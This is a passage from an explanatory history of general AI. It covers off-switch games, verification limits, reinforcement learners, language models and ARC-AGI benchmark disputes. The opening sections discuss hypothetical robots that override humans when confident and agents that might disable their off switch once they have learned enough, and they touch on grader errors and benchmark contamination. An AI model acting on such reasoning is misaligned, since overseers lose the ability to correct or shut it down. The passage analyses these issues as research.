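| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

As the robot becomes more confident, it gains less from deferring to a perfect human, and eventually gains nothing. If the human makes mistakes, deferring eventually becomes worse than not deferring. In this example, the robot defers only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own probability of being wrong, so at 99% confidence it overrides a person who is right 95% of the time.

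A machine should not always let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They conclude that giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise stresses that a robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. The danger is a machine that is confident but mistaken. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and warns against machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

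Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. This is a particular concern for a general-purpose system, which would have a great many possible actions.

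A more serious objection is that the incentive may not last. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A general learner could learn people's preferences from everything they write and do. Once it had learned all it could, it would have little reason to defer. This might do no harm if its conclusions were correct, but they could be wrong if its designers had given it a prior that excluded the truth, like the earlier taxi that gave left-hand traffic a weight of zero. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors of this kind in the robot's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

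In his 2022 essay, Russell presents the game as one of a wider class, assistance games, in which machines learn people's preferences from their behaviour. The standard model is the special case in which the machine is certain of its objective from the start. Cohen and his co-authors argued that approximate solutions to assistance games could fail in the same way as their camera example. A machine that learns about preferences from human behaviour might interfere with the behaviour it uses as evidence.

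### Can anyone check in advance?

If incentives can fail, people might hope to test a program for harmfulness before running it. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can do this for every program. Their proof uses Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop:

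1. Suppose a checker always determines correctly whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first simulates T on this input, without affecting anything outside the computer, and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program is harmful if and only if T stops.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops. Turing proved this impossible, so no such checker exists.

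For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's 1742 conjecture is that no such number exists. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to label the new program correctly.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence or objectives. It applies to any system that can run arbitrary programs, including an ordinary laptop, and that ability is the only kind of generality it involves. A real computer also has finite memory, so the question can be answered in principle, though not in any feasible amount of time.

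The theorem also doesn't rule out verifying particular programs. A checker can classify a program as "harmless", "harmful" or "not proven", and cautious people can refuse to run anything in the last group. They can also restrict what a program can do. If a heating controller can only set a temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, and every such setting is safe, its owner doesn't need to know what the code computes. Russell notes that engineers now routinely verify chip designs before production, and software and security protocols before high-stakes use.

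Such proofs check a design against a formal specification. For a heating controller, the specification can be a range of temperatures. A general-purpose system that writes text, runs code and spends money would need a formal definition of harm covering all these activities, and nobody has written one. Like the standard model, verification therefore requires people to state completely what they want, which they can't yet do.

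## 2013–2026: from one learning algorithm to one trained model

While some researchers worked out these arguments about control, others built systems that handled a wider range of problems with less engineering for each. Until about 2020, most of them wanted a single algorithm that could learn any task from scratch. Since then, most of the effort has gone into training a single network once, on very varied data, and then using it for many tasks.

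### One algorithm for many games

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, became the standard test of a general learning algorithm. They share a screen and a joystick but demand very different play. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned from the picture and the score. The network receives the last four screens, shrunk and converted to grey, and estimates the future score that would follow each available action.

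The network learns by comparing one estimate with the next. Suppose it estimates that moving left is worth 2 points. The agent moves left and scores 1 point, and the network estimates that the best action on the new screen is worth 1.5. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, moving left now appears to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points, so training raises the estimate for moving left.

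Mnih and his co-authors supplied no rules or hand-designed visual features, and used the same network for seven games. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human on three. The settings were almost identical across games. DQN chose a new action on every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it chose one on every third because the blinking lasers were invisible at four-frame intervals. During training, the researchers counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 so that one learning speed would suit all the games. This meant the agent couldn't tell a 10-point target from a 1,000-point one.

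By 2015 DQN performed comparably to a professional games tester across 49 games. But *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that each game needed its own training run, and that a network trained for one game could not play another well. DQN was a general method that produced narrow systems, like the handwriting algorithm of the 1990s.

Four later systems each removed another assumption. AlphaZero learned without human games, MuZero also learned without being given the rules, DreamerV3 used the same settings for very different tasks, and DiscoRL learned the learning rule itself.

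| System | Range of tasks | What it no longer needed | What it still assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 49 Atari games | Hand-designed visual features; settings for each game | Rewards of equal size; four screens of memory |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Chess, Go, shogi | Human games and strategy | Known rules; two players; a fully visible board |
| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari games | Rules during lookahead; an opponent | A list of legal moves at the current position; separate actions; predictable outcomes |
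| DreamerV3 (2025) | Over 150 tasks in eight domains | Separate actions; retuning for each domain | Rewards that people define; simplified controls in Minecraft |
| DiscoRL (2025) | Rules learned on up to 103 environments and tested on others | A learning rule designed by people | Environments, rewards and network designs that people choose |

All five trained a fresh network for each task, or in AlphaZero's case for each board game.

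### How MuZero and DreamerV3 plan

AlphaZero used the rules of a game in three places: to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a learned model. MuZero chooses an action as follows:

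1. A representation network turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction network estimates which actions are promising in that state and how much reward will follow.
4. A tree search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and mostly picks the action it has explored most often.

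Suppose an imagined sequence gives no reward on its first step and a reward of 1 on its second, and the prediction network estimates the value of the final state as 5. With a discount of 0.997 per step, the sequence is worth 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 5, or about 5.97. If three earlier sequences that began with the same action averaged 5, the average for that action rises to about 5.24, and the search becomes more likely to try it again.

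Training adjusts the three networks until their predictions match the actual rewards and the results of the search. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen. It can leave out a moving background, for instance, that doesn't affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score on the 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers, after 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. But DeepMind (2020) reported, when it introduced a later agent called Agent57, that MuZero scored far below the human benchmark on its hardest games. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games that learning agents had failed at for years, require a great deal of exploration.

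Some knowledge of the games also remained in the settings. For Go, the network received the last eight positions. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues increased this to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly, since a chess game can be drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Longer searches with the learned model kept improving play in Go, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 imagined sequences, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

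DreamerV3 plans during training instead of when it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines a world model with two other networks, the actor and the critic. The world model compresses what the agent observes and predicts how this compressed state will change, what reward will follow and whether the episode will continue. Starting from remembered situations, the actor chooses actions inside the model for an imagined sequence of about 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond that point. Training then strengthens the choices that led to better results than the critic predicted. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action without searching.

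Much of the work went into making one set of numerical settings suit every task. If rewards are around 1 in one task and 10,000 in another, an update that suits the small numbers can make learning unstable with the large ones. DreamerV3 handles such differences partly with a function that compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

It turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.21. This brings the two rewards much closer in size but keeps the second one larger, whereas DQN made them equal.

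With these techniques, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised algorithms in eight groups of tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. It also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires finding or making 12 items in sequence in a new, randomly generated world. Hafner and his co-authors believe it was the first algorithm to do this from scratch without human demonstrations or a specially designed series of lessons. All ten training runs succeeded within 100 million steps.

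People still helped the agent by rewarding progress through the 12 items, making crafting a single action, and making blocks break faster, since an agent that acts partly at random will almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps. They also adjusted how often the agent reused old experience to suit each benchmark's budget. The claim of a single configuration is therefore slightly too strong, although these adjustments are small compared with redesigning an algorithm for every domain.

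When Hafner and colleagues removed parts of the training signal, they found that DreamerV3 depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations and much less on predicting rewards. They suggested that future versions could first learn about the world from internet videos. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) moved in that direction with the next version, Dreamer 4, which first imitates recorded human play and then improves inside its world model. It could reach diamonds without practising in the real game, but unlike DreamerV3, it needed human data.

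### Learning the learning rule

People had designed the learning rules in all these systems. In *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues let a computer search for one. The rule is a "meta-network" that takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. At the start its parameters are random, so the agents learn nothing useful. Many agents then train with this shared rule, each in its own environment. The system works out how a small change to the rule would have improved their results, makes that change and repeats.

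The agents also make extra predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning to. By the end of the process, these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how varied the agent's own choices would be.

Disco57, a rule learned on 57 Atari games, also trained agents successfully in two other collections of environments. Oh and colleagues then added those collections to the Atari games to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules in three further games. They report that the learned rules beat or rivalled the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, and that adding more environments improved the learned rules.

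The search that found Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a much smaller scale with generated games. Disco103 is good evidence that a machine can discover a widely useful learning rule. But the environments were all simulations that people had selected, and by the no free lunch argument about learning to learn, success there can't guarantee success on tasks with a different structure.

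### The bitter lesson and its critics

DiscoRL fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described in his 2019 essay. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a simpler method that uses more computation overtakes the program. In chess, deep search defeated programs that relied on human strategy, and in speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In a passage that Ebtekar and colleagues quote, Sutton wrote that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He advised researchers to rely on search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

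DENDRAL's success over the General Problem Solver does not contradict his claim, which is about what happens over decades. He accepted that built-in knowledge wins in the short term.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in "A Better Lesson", arguing that machine learning still needed human ingenuity, but in different places. He said image recognition networks worked well because people had built in the assumption that an object's position in the image doesn't matter. People also had to design the network and collect the data for each new problem. The machine learning researcher Max Welling made a different objection in "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" (2019). A Go program can generate unlimited data by playing itself, but a self-driving car will meet rare situations for which it has hardly any. Welling thought built-in knowledge would matter much more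 where data are scarce.

Brooks's example is dated, because convolutional networks have largely given way to designs with even less built-in structure, as Ebtekar and his co-authors note. His wider point about the work of choosing data has held up better. Welling's objection also applies to the five systems in the table. They all practised in simulators, where experience is easy to gather and mistakes do no damage, so training that takes ten years of play per game would not suit a task like surgery.

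Sutton's generalisation from history is more defensible if read as advice that designers should prefer biases that suit a wide range of problems and leave the details to learning. The no free lunch theorems rule out reading it as advice to have no bias at all.

### One network for many tasks

In 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained the model on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token in a text. This broad first stage is called pretraining. They then tested the model on many tasks by describing each one in the input, often with a few worked examples. Performance usually improved when the input included examples, even though the network's parameters did not change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

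Arithmetic is a useful case because it is easy to check. GPT-3 answered 77% of two-digit additions correctly without any examples and 100% with them. With examples, it also answered about 80% of three-digit additions correctly, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Memory of those exact problems therefore cannot explain the result, but the sharp drop at four digits suggests that GPT-3 had not learned the full procedure for addition.

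Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) extended the same approach from text to action in *A Generalist Agent*. They converted words, images, joystick movements and robot arm positions into sequences of tokens, and trained a single network, Gato, to continue them. With one set of parameters, Gato could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real arm. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

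Most of the demonstrations for those tasks came from other agents, which had learned each task separately. Gato therefore shows that one modest network can perform hundreds of tasks, but it is weaker evidence about how well such a network can learn new ones. Hafner and his co-authors point out that Gato could not improve by itself. In further training on unfamiliar tasks, experience of other tasks helped with some but not with Boxing, an Atari game whose screens looked unlike most of the training data.

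### Why predicting text teaches other tasks

Pretraining minimises log loss, the measure from Solomonoff's theory. A network can reduce this loss quickly by learning spelling and common phrases. After that, a larger share of the remaining loss comes from tokens that depend on something harder to learn. The token after "The capital of Hungary is" depends on geography, and the one after "37 + 48 =" depends on arithmetic. In the record of a chess game, the next token depends on the position of the pieces.

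A network that can't do the task has to spread its probability over many answers. If 100 answers seem equally likely, its loss is about 6.6 bits each time, compared with almost zero if it can work out the right one. If one token in a million is an answer of this kind, a training set of 300 billion tokens contains 300,000 of them, and learning the task reduces the total loss by about 2 million bits.

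A network could also save those bits by memorising answers, but this takes more room as tasks grow. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 810,000 of three-digit numbers, while one procedure for adding and carrying covers them all. When a network has limited room and the text is varied enough, general procedures often need less room than memorised answers.

This explains why training on prediction pushes a model to learn many tasks, but it doesn't guarantee success at any of them. A task may be too rare to affect training much, or a crude shortcut may improve prediction almost as much as learning the task would. Predicting text well is also different from doing a task well. If people often make a particular mistake, the best predictor of their writing will reproduce it. And text contains little information about some skills, such as tying a knot.

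### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an explanation of how a network with fixed parameters can pick up a task. To predict the rest of a document, a network has to infer from its opening what kind of document it is. Examples in a prompt call on the same ability. In effect, the network combines the answers for every task that the prompt might be illustrating:

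P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over tasks.

Suppose the prompt contains "3 → 6", and only two tasks are plausible: adding 3, with a weight of 0.7, and doubling, with a weight of 0.3. The example fits both equally well, so the weights don't change. The next example, "5 → 10", fits only doubling. If text about either task gives the correct answer 95% of the time and any particular wrong answer 1% of the time, the weight on doubling rises to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 98%. The most likely continuation of "8 →" changes from 11 to 16, while the model's parameters stay the same.

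Xie and his co-authors proved that this works for artificial text with a simple hidden structure, and small networks trained on such text did learn in context, though real text is much messier. Their account also suggests a serious limit on generality. A network might only be able to recognise tasks it has already met, because under Bayes' rule a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

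An experiment on linear regression suggests that more varied training can remove this limit. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave small networks noisy examples of hidden formulas and had them predict the next value. Networks trained on few formulas behaved as though no others existed and failed on new ones. Networks trained on more than a certain number of formulas also handled new ones, roughly as well as a standard statistical method whose prior covers every formula of that type. These networks had learned a general method, but only for linear regression.

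### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used much more varied training data. They generated programs at random, ran them and trained networks to predict the output. If a coin toss determines each bit, a program's probability of being generated equals its weight in Solomonoff induction.

The weighted mixture is the best possible predictor for such data. The researchers proved that a flexible enough network would approach Solomonoff induction as the limits on the programs' running time and memory were gradually removed, provided that training found the best parameters. In their experiments, larger transformers predicted the programs' output better. Networks trained on this output also transferred some of their ability to other kinds of sequence.

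This is a way to get a broad inductive bias without human text. Someone must still choose the programming language, which serves as the reference machine. The networks were small, the sequences were short, and the researchers had to stop programs that ran for too long. Because nobody can compute the true target, the researchers could not measure exactly how close the networks came to it. Like Solomonoff induction, the networks only predicted and did not act.

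### Why a general agent must model its environment

MuZero and DreamerV3 have explicit models of their environments, while DQN and GPT-3 have no component designed to model theirs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* whether an agent could be general without any model of its environment. They proved that, under certain conditions, an accurate model can always be worked out from the agent's choices.

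Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then use the drill". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover an estimate whose error is at most

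√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often turning the key starts an old car. The observer lets the agent aim either for the car to start at most 60 times in 100 attempts or for it to start more than 60 times. The two goals require different first actions, so the agent's first action reveals which one it is pursuing. The observer repeats this with other thresholds to find where the agent's choice switches. That threshold, as a fraction of the 100 attempts, is close to the true probability.

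For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 with 11 subgoals, 0.07 with 101 and 0.007 with 10,001. A tenfold improvement in accuracy requires about a hundred times as many subgoals. Richens and his co-authors also proved that no such bound holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals, because these agents can act perfectly without their choices revealing the probabilities.

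The theorem is about information in the agent's behaviour. It doesn't imply that the agent stores a model in a form people could read or uses one to plan. The theorem also assumes full visibility, which excludes driving, teaching and most other real tasks. The agent must do well at every goal in a very large set, including odd ones such as making a car start at most 60 times in 100. A useful assistant might fail at many of these, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

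Within those limits, the result supports one premise of the off-switch argument. If an agent can reliably reach a wide range of multi-step goals in a world that contains its own off switch, its behaviour must carry information about what the switch does. The theorem gives no reason to think the agent would want to disable the switch.

### How much people still supply

GPT-3's training data contained an enormous amount of human knowledge, although nobody had to give it a table of operators or have a chemist write its rules. It trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 times the number of words a child hears by adolescence, which is commonly estimated at up to 100 million. People also shaped the data. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, keeping mostly pages that resembled a collection it considered good. It then trained the network on Wikipedia more than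 three times over, but used less than half of the filtered web text.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, added later stages of training based on human judgement. They employed about 40 people to write example answers and rank the network's outputs. A second network learned to predict the rankings and supplied the reward for further training. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

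Since then, developers have also trained models on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics with known answers and code with tests. This requires fewer human ratings, but people still have to select the problems and write the grader. Many subjects also have no reliable automatic test. The grader defines the model's objective, so mistakes in it bring back the difficulty Russell found in the standard model.

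Some choices never appear in the data, including hyperparameters, which are settings that people fix for a learning system, such as the number of layers or the speed of learning. In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty decisions about hyperparameters, data, training method and evaluation, and sometimes several hundred. He argues that larger models have hidden this work without reducing it. People who use a pretrained model still choose prompts, examples, documents to retrieve and settings for further training.

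Kriuk accepts that scale has produced very wide coverage, but he objects that models adapt to new tasks only with human help and can't change their own structure. A transformer, for example, remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better. He also claims that the information people put into a system has grown along with the models, and that building and running a leading model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more people than a narrow one did in 2016.

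He gives few measurements to support the claim about information, and counting decisions gives important and trivial ones equal weight. Counting prompts as hyperparameters is also debatable. An instruction such as "translate this letter into French" specifies what the user wants, and a human translator would need it too. Searching through twenty wordings for the only one that works is much closer to engineering.

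Human specification could also have grown in total while shrinking to a sentence for many new tasks. Ernst and Newell had to write a new description and a new table for each of the General Problem Solver's eleven tasks. Developers of a language model do vastly more work, but they do most of it before anyone names a particular task, and millions of later tasks share it. This is real progress towards a system that needs no engineering for each problem. It is much weaker evidence of a method that makes few assumptions, because the text, the graders and the selected tasks all put human knowledge into the model before it is given the problem.

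## 2019–2026: measuring generality, from Chollet's definition to ARC-AGI-3

All this human knowledge makes it hard to tell how much of a language model's skill its developers "bought", in Chollet's sense. He illustrated the problem with an imaginary program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited recordings of play, it could master any video game, but it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored.

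Chollet's examples include OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Testing more skills doesn't solve the problem if developers know the tests in advance, because they can prepare the system for each one. Chollet therefore wanted tests with tasks that were new to both the system and its developers.

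### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Each task in the range contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the total is an average over tasks, with more weight on those that people value more. The last three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well:

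- **Priors** are the part of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. A repeated lesson counts again if the system has not yet absorbed it, so a slow learner's total can exceed 1.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part that someone would still have to write, given the system's initial state and the shortest program that was perfect in training.

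A program can be perfect in training and still fail on new cases. Suppose a learner must label numbers true or false, and its training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right. Chollet concluded that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that past tasks did not need.

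The table applies the formula to three systems that reach the same skill at the same task, with invented numbers.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner that needs every lesson five times | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| System whose developers built in most of the solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

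A test of skill alone would rank the three equally. But nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because they rely on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that humans can do instead of the universal range that Legg and Hutter used. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word.

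### An ARC puzzle

Chollet also published a test based on the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after" grid. In a simplified version of one puzzle, every grid contains a red shape and a blue shape, and a person might solve it like this:

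1. Group the coloured squares into two objects.
2. Compare the first pair of grids. The blue shape has stayed in place and the red one has moved down four squares.
3. Try the rule "red moves down four squares" on the second pair. Red has moved two squares to the right there, so the rule is wrong.
4. Look for a rule that fits both pairs, such as "red moves towards blue until they touch".
5. Check this rule on the third pair, then draw the answer for the new grid, where blue is to the left of red.

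The answer must be correct in every square, and the test-taker has three attempts. The puzzle requires an idea of objects and contact, but no language or schooling. Chollet limited ARC to "core knowledge" of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. He wrote 1,000 puzzles with different rules and kept 200 of them private so that neither developers nor their systems could prepare for them.

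### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the test and calls the original version ARC-AGI-1. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the early competitions. In 2020 the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand, much as people had supplied the General Problem Solver's operators. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5%. Its main technique was test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters to each puzzle's examples before answering. In late 2024 rapid progress also came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were reasoning models, or language models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

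*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced puzzles that were harder to solve by trying many programs. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals. The best entry in the 2025 competition, by a team from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24%. Reported scores for the leading commercial models rose from 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

Part of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The private puzzles are then new to the model, but they closely resemble ones it has practised. The foundation believes that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6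 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the data raised the score.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Each game comes without instructions, so the player has to discover by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

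The designers tried to make every game different from existing video games and from each other. One check was whether a single program could solve two of the games with half as much code as two separate programs. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept two hidden sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and one for competitions. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

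The foundation scores each level by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the player takes and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one who takes 100 gets 1%. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one who finishes all five with twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25%.

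The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The table lists results from 2026 on the foundation's own minimal interface, which carries forward only what the model chooses to write down.

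| Month | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

The March figure comes from the foundation's April revision. It is so low that the model can hardly have got past the opening levels. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using five times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.3%.

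ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's run on 3 September cost $26,098, or about $475 per game across 55 games. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Measured by cost, Astra was far less efficient than people, even where it needed few actions.

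### The dispute over memory

On the same day, the foundation reported a second score for Astra of 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817. The difference came from the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and inputs.

At the launch in March, the foundation had refused to use any special harness for official scores, because it wanted to measure the model and not the ingenuity of the people preparing it. It had good evidence for this policy from a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with three public games in mind. The harness let a model run code to search its record of past moves. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but the score on another stayed at 0%.

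In July OpenAI objected that the official test handicapped its models. The interface deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the interface also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

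The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is its minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, but never below 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected its own coverage, since Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

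Very little of the gap between Astra's two scores seems to come from engineering for these particular games. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its chat and coding products, and they contain no hints about how to play. The human testers could also remember their earlier thoughts, although they had no notepad. The Duke harness was different because its designers had particular games in mind. The foundation still has a sensible reason to keep the Standard harness, which allows fair comparisons between companies. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

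Neither harness shows how a developer trained its model. A company could train a model on thousands of imitation games, and it would then need little special software in the test. The foundation tries to discount such preparation, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The hidden games make direct memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out practice on similar games.

Developers' self-reported scores warrant more caution. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using its own harness. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on those games can mean.

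ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. But it does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules, predictable outcomes and a definite way to win. In Russell's terms, they test whether a system can discover unknown rules, but not whether it can cope with unpredictable outcomes, continuous movement or time pressure.

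### One general factor

Another way to look for generality is to compare results across many tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*. Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

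This pattern makes it possible to summarise a model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. In its basic form, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty))),

where s sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If s is 0.1, a model ten points higher scores about 73%. The method chooses the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

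Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum gave positive weight to every major benchmark and captured about half of the variation. The rest was mostly consistent with noise, except for a weaker pattern in which some models were good at operating computers and completing long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme examples were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

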